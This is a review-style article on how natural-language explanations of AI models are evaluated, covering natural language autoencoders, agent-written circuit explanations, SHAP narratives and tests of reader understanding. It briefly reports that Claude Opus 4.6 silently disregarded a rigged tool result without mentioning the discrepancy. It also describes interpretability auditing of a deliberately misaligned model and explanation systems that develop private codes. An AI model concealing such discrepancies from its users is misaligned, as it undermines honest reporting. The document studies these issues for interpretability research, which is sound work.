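The reconstructor learns to predict h from z by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it generates several texts for the same activation, and a text's reward is higher the more closely the reconstructor can reproduce h from it. Training then makes texts like those with higher rewards more likely.

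L does not require z to be readable, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text. They asked Opus to describe the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and they acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from this starting point.

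The finished verbalizer still writes in the style of those summaries, in short paragraphs with topic headings. Some of its text may therefore reflect Opus's guesses about how language models work.

### Fraction of variance explained

The raw error L is hard to interpret, because it depends on how much the activations vary in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

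FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

This is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than the average and 1 if they are perfect. Here is an invented example with two activations of only two numbers each, whose average is (3, 3):

| Activation h | Rebuilt ĥ | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (2, 4) | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2² + 2² = 8 |
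| (5, 1) | (4, 2) | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2² + 2² = 8 |

The FVE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, even though each rebuilt activation is only halfway from the average to the true one. The score is above 0.5 because it squares the distances.

A real activation has thousands of numbers, and the method first rescales it to a length of 1. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. By the same arithmetic, the typical error at the end is still 45% to 63% of the error from guessing the average. A high FVE also doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence in the text is true.

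### A published verbalization

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then verbalized the activation at the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line. The text has five paragraphs:

| Opening of the paragraph | Excerpt |
|---|---|
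| "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" | "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit" |
| "Informal, playful poetry collection format" | "simple children's verse or nonsense poetry" |
| "Fragmentary amateur content with varied topics" | "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." |
| "Recognizable joke template" | "A hopping, hungry rabbit" |
| "Final token 'rabbit' followed by newline" | "He was a hungry rabbit" |

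The rabbit appears throughout, which suggests that the activation already contained the rhyme. To test this, the researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings made little sense.

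Much of the text is false, however, if taken literally. There is no white jacket in the prompt, and the line ended with "grab it", not "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading such texts for their themes and trusting claims more when they recur at several tokens. A newcomer who doesn't know this could reasonably conclude that the poem already contained the word "rabbit". Training also doesn't reward good writing, and the writing got worse as training went on.

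The text is also a descriptive explanation, because it describes one activation at one point. To explain a whole answer, someone has to connect several such texts. In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to solve and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The researchers read the NLA's verbalizations at different tokens and inferred that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. They wrote this narrative themselves, using the verbalizations as clues, and then supported it with a separate method that traces how features affect the output.

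One advantage of an NLA over an oracle is that it doesn't need a question, which might suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, and one responded to a query about bypassing electronic locks with an invented explanation about memorable brand names.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the public NLAs for four open models on activations that don't come from any text. The researchers combined the activations for three words, as in "king − man + woman", and checked whether the verbalizer named the fourth, "queen". When the activations were taken at the words themselves, the verbalizer named the fourth word in 80% to 87% of its texts and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to the activation itself, although single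 words are much simpler than the reasoning behind a long answer.

### HyVE: agents that test their explanations

A description of an activation doesn't explain what the network's parts do with it. To study this, researchers look for a circuit, the small group of components that carries out a particular task. Programs can now locate circuits, but people still do most of the explaining. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code. HyVE receives a circuit that someone has already located and helps explain it.

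One of their examples is a small network that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the letters c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE explains each component in three steps:

1. It observes the component. Here it found that the size of the first component's output differed between "x" and other letters.
2. It forms a hypothesis, in this case that the component detects "x".
3. It designs an experiment to test the hypothesis. It swapped the component's outputs between "x" and other letters, and the network's answers changed as if the letters themselves had changed.

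If the experiment refutes the hypothesis, HyVE forms a new one, for up to three rounds per component. It then gives each component one of five role labels and a note on its function, and describes the task of the whole circuit.

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small circuits with 163 components. They knew what each component did because the networks implement short programs. Two language models scored the notes and task descriptions, and the researchers used the lower score.

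| Model running HyVE | Correct role labels | Quality of notes (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The best average scores are only a little above 0.5, the score for a partly correct note. The share of tasks identified looks more impressive, but HyVE may be able to guess the task from the examples it also receives of each network's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent. It identified as many as HyVE did with the same underlying model, even though it tested a component's effect in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four.

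They also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's notes correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini's notes had scored highest on the small circuits. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the logit lens could read the answer from it. It is easy to make the same mistake with any method in this section, because an activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

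### Who reads these texts?

Khan and colleagues present HyVE as an assistant for human researchers. They say researchers should be able to see its failed experiments and shouldn't accept an explanation without a successful test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling how models behave, which are jobs for specialists.

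Anthropic's introduction to NLAs for the public, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), contrasts their readable text with the output of earlier tools, which "trained researchers need to carefully interpret". Anyone can try NLAs for several open models on the website Neuronpedia, where Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as a way to read a model's internal thoughts "in plain English".

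But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly tested the texts on other language models. In their main test of usefulness, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved strangely. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. Language models also graded the texts in the other evaluations, and two researchers checked 186 of those grades by hand.

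These results show that a capable language model can extract something useful from the texts, at least occasionally. We can't infer from them how a non-expert would do, because the agent could also question the model under investigation and test its guesses. A simple, direct test would be to give people the rabbit text and ask them how the couplet will end and whether the word "rabbit" has already appeared.

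## Automated checks of whether the text matches the model

Researchers can check some properties of a generated text without human readers. They can compare the text with the evidence behind it, measure how much it resembles a narrative, or have another language model grade it. These checks are practical to run on thousands of texts.

### Rank, sign and value agreement

It is easy to compare two tables, but harder to compare a table with a paragraph. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, solve this by having a second language model turn the paragraph back into a table. This extraction model lists each feature in the text, its order of importance, whether it raised or lowered the output, and its value if the text gives one. An ordinary program then compares the list with the SHAP scores and the data:

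agreement = number of matching entries / number of entries extracted

Doing this separately for the three kinds of entry gives rank agreement, sign agreement and value agreement. All three measure fidelity.

Suppose a text about the loan applicant reads: "Her age of 22 mattered most and counted in her favour. The size of the loan counted against her, and so did the fact that she rents."

| Feature | Rank: scores / text | Pushes towards: scores / text | Value: data / text |
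|---|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 1 / 2 | bad credit / bad credit | 3,632 EUR / not given |
| Age | 2 / 1 | good credit / good credit | 22 / 22 |
| Housing | 3 / 3 | good credit / bad credit | rents / rents |

Only housing has the right rank, so rank agreement is 1/3. Two of the three directions are right, so sign agreement is 2/3. Value agreement is 2/2, because the missing loan amount doesn't count.

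The least serious of these mistakes gets the lowest score. Swapping the loan amount and age counts as two rank errors, even though the two features' scores are nearly the same size (0.13 and 0.12). The sign error about renting is worse because it would mislead the reader about whether renting raises or lowers the model's output.

### How often the texts are wrong

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues applied these measures to texts about football awards, credit risk and student grades. Four language models from 2024 each wrote 60 texts, each covering four features, and the researchers repeated this four times. The texts gave the right direction for 96% to nearly 100% of features, and at least 96% of the values they stated were right. They were less accurate on ranks, and Llama-3 got about 82% of those right. The researchers also wrote 60 texts themselves, which had 94% to 97% of the ranks and about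 97% of the directions right.

The extraction model, GPT-4o, seems good enough for this job. It found errors in all 60 texts that the researchers generated from scrambled scores. It also flagged eight of the human texts, seven of which were wrong or ambiguous.

Rank agreement fell substantially, by 0.13 to 0.19, with a shorter prompt that left out the instruction to pay attention to rank and sign.

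A more worrying result came from an experiment that reversed the order and the signs of the SHAP scores before giving them to the writing models. Scoring five goals, for example, might then appear to lower a football team's chance of an award. The models should have reported the reversed effects, however odd they looked, but in 15% to 31% of cases the text gave the original direction, which the models had never received. On the student data, the models most often did this with past failures, which the reversed scores presented as helping a student pass.

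The language models apparently relied on their prior assumptions rather than the table. People most need an explanation when the model being explained has learned something strange, and this evidence suggests that explanations are also most likely to be wrong in those cases. The ordinary error rate of 4% or less is therefore too low an estimate for surprising features. However, the reversed tables were unusually absurd, and newer language models may do better.

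An error rate per feature also understates how many texts contain an error. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 texts in which 96% of the directions, 99% of the values and about 90% of the ranks were right, yet 30 of the texts had at least one mistake. He and Martens chose this batch, the worst of four, to leave room for improvement.

They then had language models revise the texts, using a checker like the one above to point out errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after a second. Feedback that also explained how to fix each mistake didn't help, and eight or nine faulty texts remained. Adding an agent to improve the flow of the text lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets.

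Some of the remaining errors occurred because the checker misread a correct text. He and Martens therefore had five language models extract the information and vote, which improved the results for four of the five models they tested. But the same kind of checker guided the revisions and counted the errors, so part of the improvement may be that the texts became easier for the checker to read.

### Explingo's grades

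Zytek and colleagues had a language model, which they call the Grader, grade the texts directly. It agreed with human labels on 96% of the 50 texts tested for accuracy and 96% of the 50 tested for completeness. In the accuracy test, it passed one of the 16 inaccurate texts and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. The researchers had adjusted the prompts until agreement on these same texts was above 95%, so agreement is probably lower on new texts.

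They then graded 2,197 texts from Explingo's Narrator, with different numbers of samples for it to imitate. Each property is worth up to 4 points:

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| Five written by hand | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.7 |
| One by hand, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

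The Grader rated the Narrator as always accurate when it had no handwritten samples. With five samples, its accuracy score fell to 78% of the maximum. The total grade still rose because the texts became shorter and closer to the desired style, so choosing a prompt by total grade would mean rejecting the most accurate one.

The accuracy of the mixture of handwritten and generated samples, which otherwise looks like a good compromise, is uncertain. A separate breakdown of the two best settings by dataset gives an average accuracy score of about 3.2 rather than 3.8. The low scores come from two datasets that the Grader may have scored incorrectly. In one, about malware in PDF files, it rejected every text. Zytek and colleagues suspect this happened because the texts called files "large" and the Grader had no typical sizes to compare them with.

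In the other dataset, a text correctly reported that broad gills and a lack of odour had pushed the model towards predicting that a mushroom was poisonous. The Grader marked this inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious because mistakes about mushrooms are dangerous. The Grader may also have judged whether the claim was plausible instead of looking up the sign, as the writing models seem to have done with the reversed scores.

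### XstrAI against 11 baselines

Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI, which writes separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists, with 11 other configurations on 208 predictions of diabetes and stroke. One was their own version of Explingo. The other ten were simpler versions of XstrAI, some with a single general prompt, some with a prompt that named the audience, and some with a reviewer. Using GPT-5.4-mini to extract the information, they got these agreement scores:

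| System | Audience | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI | Clinicians | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI | Data scientists | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| XstrAI | Patients | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt (Qwen) | Patients | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 |
| Explingo | General | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.871 |

XstrAI scored lowest on the texts for patients, the non-experts in this study. Two of the low scores are partly due to deliberate choices to omit raw values and to move features that a patient can change towards the top. But these choices don't explain the sign agreement of only 0.70, compared with 0.99 for a single prompt for the same audience.

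Some of these texts may leave a direction unclear instead of reversing it. A stricter program that searched for words such as "raises" and "lowers" gave Explingo a sign agreement of only 0.075, even though GPT-5.4-mini could work out nearly all of Explingo's directions. A missing direction seems to lower the score as much as a wrong one. Either way, a capable language model could not work out the right direction for about 30% of the features in XstrAI's texts for patients, so we shouldn't expect patients to.

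The language-model judges liked these texts anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 ranked the texts from all 14 systems (the baselines and XstrAI's three versions) for each audience. Musicco and colleagues converted the rankings into a strength s for each system, such that

probability that A ranks above B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

For clinicians, XstrAI's strength was 1.71 above the runner-up's, which means it would win about 85% of comparisons between the two. For patients, it would win about 84% of comparisons with the runner-up, the single prompt in the table. For data scientists, it came third, behind two single prompts that named the audience.

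The judges therefore preferred a text with a sign agreement of 0.70 to one with 0.99. They may have given more weight to tone and simplicity, which is reasonable for a patient text, but their preference is not a substitute for checking the content. The judges also agreed with each other much less on the clinician texts than on the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.34 to 0.45 for the clinician texts and 0.82 to 0.90 for the patient and data-scientist texts. Musicco and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable clinical styles, but the low agreement still makes XstrAI's first place with clinicians less convincing.

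In another test, the judges matched each of XstrAI's texts to its intended audience every time. This shows that the three versions differ, but not that they suit their readers. A standard readability formula put the texts for patients at about a twelfth-grade level, which is harder than most health leaflets should be.

Musicco and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, five per audience, who each rated six of XstrAI's texts from 1 to 5. The "patients" were people without medical or technical backgrounds. Their average ratings were 4.2 for understanding the factors behind the prediction, 3.8 for clarity, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. Clinicians gave higher ratings, including 4.7 for understanding. Nobody rated a baseline, so the survey can't show that XstrAI improved anything, and five people per group is very few. The understanding ratings were also self-reported, and nobody tested whether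 readers knew which factors raised the prediction and which lowered it.

### Measuring whether a text is a narrative

Agreement scores don't distinguish a narrative from a list. For that, Cedro and Martens propose seven metrics based on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

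Low perplexity is a poor sign of quality, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Cedro and Martens instead ask how much the perplexity rises when they shuffle the sentences. Their Continuous Structure Rate is

CSR = (shuffled perplexity − ordered perplexity) / ordered perplexity

Suppose shuffling raises a narrative's perplexity from 12 to 18 and a list's from 5 to 6. The narrative scores (18 − 12) / 12 = 0.50 and the list scores (6 − 5) / 5 = 0.20. The narrative is expected to score higher because the order of its sentences matters more. For the two real texts about the loan applicant, the narrative scored 0.52 and the descriptive text 0.40. The gap is modest, possibly because the descriptive text numbers its features, so its order matters too.

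A second metric rewards varied wording that is still predictable:

Fluency-Diversity Rate = D² / ln(PPL)

where D is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct. The other five measure how quickly perplexity falls as each sentence is added, and adjust this for the variety of word pairs, the variety of vocabulary, or the share of connectives, causal phrases or verbs. The narrative about the loan applicant contains one causal phrase on their list, "as a result", and the descriptive text contains none. The formula then divides by zero, so the descriptive text gets no score at all on that metric.

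Cedro and Martens wrote a text with no explanatory content to show why standard metrics aren't enough. The text includes the claim that "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction".

| Metric | Real narrative | Empty text |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Distinct words | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Verbs | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Connectives | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Perplexity | 15.1 | 17.4 |

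The empty text scores better than the real narrative on three of the five and comes fairly close on the other two. This supports their criticism of the standard metrics, but at least one of the new metrics has the same weakness. Putting the empty text's figures into the Fluency-Diversity Rate gives 0.94² / ln(17.37) = 0.31, the same as the real narrative's score.

Across six datasets, texts written by language models ranked above templates on the seven metrics taken together, and XAIstories did especially well. Results on individual metrics were less consistent. For example, templates had a higher Continuous Structure Rate than XAIstories on two datasets, those for predicting reoffending (0.15 versus 0.13) and stroke (0.24 versus 0.22).

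Measures of narrativity also don't show whether a text is true. Cedro and Martens added their rules for writing narratives to Explingo's prompt, and on the credit data this version had the highest average Continuous Structure Rate, 0.27. Yet its text about the loan applicant listed renting and the length of the loan as raising her risk, when both had lowered it. The text ended with the claim that the loan amount tipped the prediction towards higher risk, although the model had predicted that she was a good risk.

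Perplexity-based metrics don't reliably catch implausible reasoning. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured the perplexity of the reasons that narratives add to the evidence, such as the claim that aggressive play is unpopular in football. When they made 47 such reasons absurd by hand, perplexity rose for all but five. But it did not consistently rise when language models had to justify reversed SHAP scores, because the models wrote sensible-sounding reasons for the absurd direction.

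### Enough to rebuild an activation, but not true

Texts about activations are harder to check because there is no table of correct answers. Training for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead rewards texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction doesn't make the text a true description.

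Suppose the verbalizer writes "a rainy Tuesday" whenever an activation is about loans. Because the reconstructor trains on these texts, it can learn to associate the phrase with loans and rebuild the activation perfectly, even though the phrase doesn't describe it. The penalty that keeps NLA texts close to ordinary summaries makes them readable but doesn't guarantee that they are true.

Šekrst and Geld compare this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If their explanation had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have had this effect. The check did not depend on a model that had learned to work with the explanation.

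The developers of NLAs also ran experiments of this kind, such as the one that replaced the rabbit with a mouse. In another, they edited a text to say that even numbers are "penalized" instead of "rewarded" and used the difference in the same way, which changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection. But they argue that the edit may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt, so the result can't establish that the original text correctly described a belief the model already had. Their argument seems right for that experiment, but it doesn't measure how often the texts are false.

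### How much of the detail is invented?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each NLA text into separate claims and compare them with the passage that the activation came from. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, the passage contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. These claims made up 55% to 75% of the text. Three NLAs that the researchers trained themselves did about as badly, with 78% to 84% of claims unsupported or contradicted.

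In one example, the source passage gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The text correctly reflects that the passage is about his real name, and the invented surnames share some letters with the right one, but a reader would learn three wrong names.

An unsupported claim can still be true of the model, so these percentages aren't exact error rates. For example, a model may be planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before the word appears in the passage, and a text that reported this plan would count as unsupported. This can't justify the three names, and we have no estimate of how many unsupported claims it does justify.

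The invention also got worse with training. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose as reconstructions improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three NLAs. Because both changed over the same training, the correlations don't prove that one caused the other, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether the link is necessary.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstructor uses the details in the text. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from one released NLA's texts with a false alternative, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The reconstructions were still good, scoring 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). They stayed good when the texts were paraphrased but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so they seem to depend on the text's general meaning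 and not on its particular facts.

The 2% is a lower bound, because the same kind of test detected a topic only 28% of the time in a control where Dingeto knew the activation contained it. Still, the result helps explain why so much detail is wrong, since training doesn't reward getting a name right if changing it makes no difference to the reconstruction.

Dingeto also showed that the code-name problem can happen. He trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents he knew exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When he switched to a reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbalizer, the share of this wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This is good evidence that the two models had developed a private code.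 The released NLA he tested appeared to have a different problem, because most of the specific facts seemed to be absent from the activation itself.

### The texts also became more useful

The texts are still informative despite containing so much invention. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the NLA's text and asked it questions about the original passage, such as its topic, its sentiment or whether it named a particular person. With texts from the four released NLAs, the language model answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. It also picked the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time, and it could often predict whether the model under study would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

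A reader could get many of these questions right from the topic alone, so the researchers added a harder test. If the passage is "Alice lent Bob a book", they also take the NLA's text for "Bob lent Alice a book" and ask who lent the book. They then calculate

separation = ln(probability of the right answer with the matching text / probability with the other text)

A text that mentions only a book and a loan scores zero. Before reconstruction training, the average separation was about 0.6 to 1.1, meaning the matching text made the right answer roughly 2 to 3 times as likely. Within a few hundred training steps, the separation rose to between 1.2 and 2.4, meaning the matching text made the right answer roughly 3 to 11 times as likely.

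This is the strongest evidence for the method. Training on reconstruction makes the texts more informative about the particular passage, including details that affect the answer. This is consistent with the developers' advice to read NLA texts for recurring themes and not to trust single claims. But the reader in these tests was a language model choosing from a list of answers. A person who reads the paragraph about Jonn Hart without such a list has to decide which parts to believe, and nothing in the text shows which parts are reliable.

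### Two remedies

Lek and colleagues want to improve the reward. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single guess at the activation, so useful information in the text can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation has two numbers and is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), the squared errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. If the text then reveals that the second number is zero, only the first two possibilities remain. Their errors, 0 and 4, still average 2, so the reward doesn't increase even though the text has ruled out half the possibilities.

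Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, along with the text. If the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), the original could equally well be (1, 0) or (0, 1). The text lets the reconstructor rule out (0, 1), so the same information now earns a reward.

In tests on three language models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, and its texts had fewer writing defects. It does not remove the cause of the problem, because the reward still depends on predicting the activation rather than on whether each claim is true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still reward unsupported wording.

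Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model that researchers want to explain. While that model trains, simple additional predictors must recover chosen facts from its activations. This pushes the model to store those facts in an accessible form, so that a new verbalizer can describe them accurately. In the artificial scenarios, the new verbalizer's text was correct on nearly all the chosen facts, and the private codes disappeared.

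RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. A newly trained probe (a simple classifier that reads the activation) reliably detected the chosen words, but the verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with near zero without RECAP. Making 64 words readable raised the model's perplexity by about 1%, within the margin of error, while making 512 words readable raised it by 15% to 22%.

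The probe may be more useful than the improved text. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen content, the probe scores the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Its performance hardly changed when Dingeto edited the texts to deceive the reconstructor. A system could therefore check claims against the probe before showing them to readers. But RECAP requires someone to choose the facts in advance and retrain the model, so it can't help with an unexpected fact or with a model that is already in use.

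### A perfect score and a misled reader

A text can pass every check against SHAP scores and still be wrong about the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explicitly assume that SHAP scores are faithful. If the scores show an effect of the applicant's sex when the model uses only income, a text that reports this effect would get full marks for agreement, and Explingo's Grader would rate a text that omitted it as less complete. Checks on activation texts have a similar gap because they compare claims with the source passage, not with what the model computed from it.

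A text can also describe the model accurately and still mislead its reader. The descriptive explanation of the loan decision would get perfect agreement scores, but it doesn't explain its plus and minus signs, so a reader could get the direction of every effect backwards.

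## How a reader's understanding is measured

To find out whether a text misleads its readers, researchers have to test the readers. They have six main ways to do this, and for the loan model the questions might look like this:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand why the model made this prediction?" (1 to 5) |
| Comprehension question | "Did this applicant's age raise or lower her predicted risk?" |
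| Forward simulation | "Here is a new applicant. Will the model rate him a good or a bad risk?" |
| Counterfactual simulation | "The model rated this applicant a good risk. What would it predict if she were 45?" |
| Elicited account | "Explain in your own words how the model rates applicants." |
| Decision task | "Here is the model's rating. Would you lend to this applicant?" |

People can do well on any of these without understanding the model, though some make it harder than others.

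### Self-ratings

Self-ratings measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand a model. Sometimes researchers ask a single question. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked participants "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, combined several statements into an Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate, for example, whether they understand the explanation and whether it seems detailed enough and complete.

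Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the deliberately bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few people, not statistically significant. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as some false statements, so a volunteer could mark them down without noticing what was false. A fluent narrative whose only error is a reversed sign would not be sparse or contain irrelevant details.

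A high self-rating therefore shows that readers are satisfied, but the explanation may still be wrong. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a link between participants' ratings and their ability to predict the model's output. For film reviews, they estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. These results don't rule out a small link, but they suggest that ratings are a poor substitute for a test.

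### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are particularly bad at judging how well they understand how something works. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later article on the same effect, people rated their understanding lower after they had to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

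The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or narratives such as film plots. This could be a problem for narrative explanations, which present a mechanism as a plot. A reader might be right that she knows the story but mistake this for knowledge of the model. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar confusion, in which people who can operate a device think they know how its parts produce its behaviour. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out that people may also think they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI.

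In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP scores. Participants played private lenders, and a random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. A table of 16 borrowers showed each value in red or blue depending on its SHAP score, with no generated text. Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one.

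Participants rated their understanding several times on a 7-point scale. A 1 meant knowing which features the model uses and what it predicts, a 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how the values interact.

| When participants rated themselves | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without SHAP scores | not asked | 4.33 |
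| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants' final ratings were lower than the ones they gave before seeing any SHAP scores. Writing an explanation lowered ratings substantially only in the moderated group, whose members spent 11 minutes on it on average, compared with 7 minutes in the online group. Trying to explain something may reveal gaps in understanding only to people who make a real effort.

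Participants correctly answered an average of 2.85 out of eight prediction questions with a moderator and 2.66 online. Guessing would give about 1.9. This is a poor result, but the test was strict. Six of the questions required participants to choose the correct 20-point range for the predicted risk, and across the test their answers were on average only a little more than one range away. Some participants may have lowered their ratings too far after hearing that they had got three out of eight. Everyone who took the test saw SHAP scores, so we can't tell how much the scores helped.

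The ratings depended on when people were asked. In most surveys, people rate their understanding of a model right after reading the explanation, which is when both groups gave their highest ratings.

### Comprehension questions

The comprehension score is the share of comprehension questions, each with a known right answer, that a reader gets right. A high score shows that readers found the relevant information and interpreted it correctly. Someone who reads the loan applicant's positive SHAP score as good news would get a question about its meaning wrong.

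Readers who can see the explanation while answering may only need to find the right sentence. They may also know the answer already. Most people would guess that a large loan counts against an applicant, so a correct answer about the loan is weak evidence that they understood the explanation. A question about her age is more informative, because readers are less likely to guess that the model counted her youth in her favour. Researchers can measure the effect of prior knowledge by giving the same questions to people who haven't read the explanation.

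Questions can also cover the whole model. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants saw an AI's decisions about documents and then rated the relevance of each feature, such as the colour of the parchment or the number of words. Such a list needs to contain some irrelevant features, or a reader who rates every feature as relevant will get a perfect score.

### Predicting what the model will do

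Someone with a good mental model should be able to predict the real model's output on a case they haven't seen. This is forward simulation. It is only a fair test if the explanation doesn't contain the answer, so Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases from the ones they explained:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases.
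3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output on the same new cases again.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. However, participants also saw the examples and attempted the cases twice, so some of the improvement could come from practice. A separate group that repeated the same steps without explanations would show how much practice contributes.

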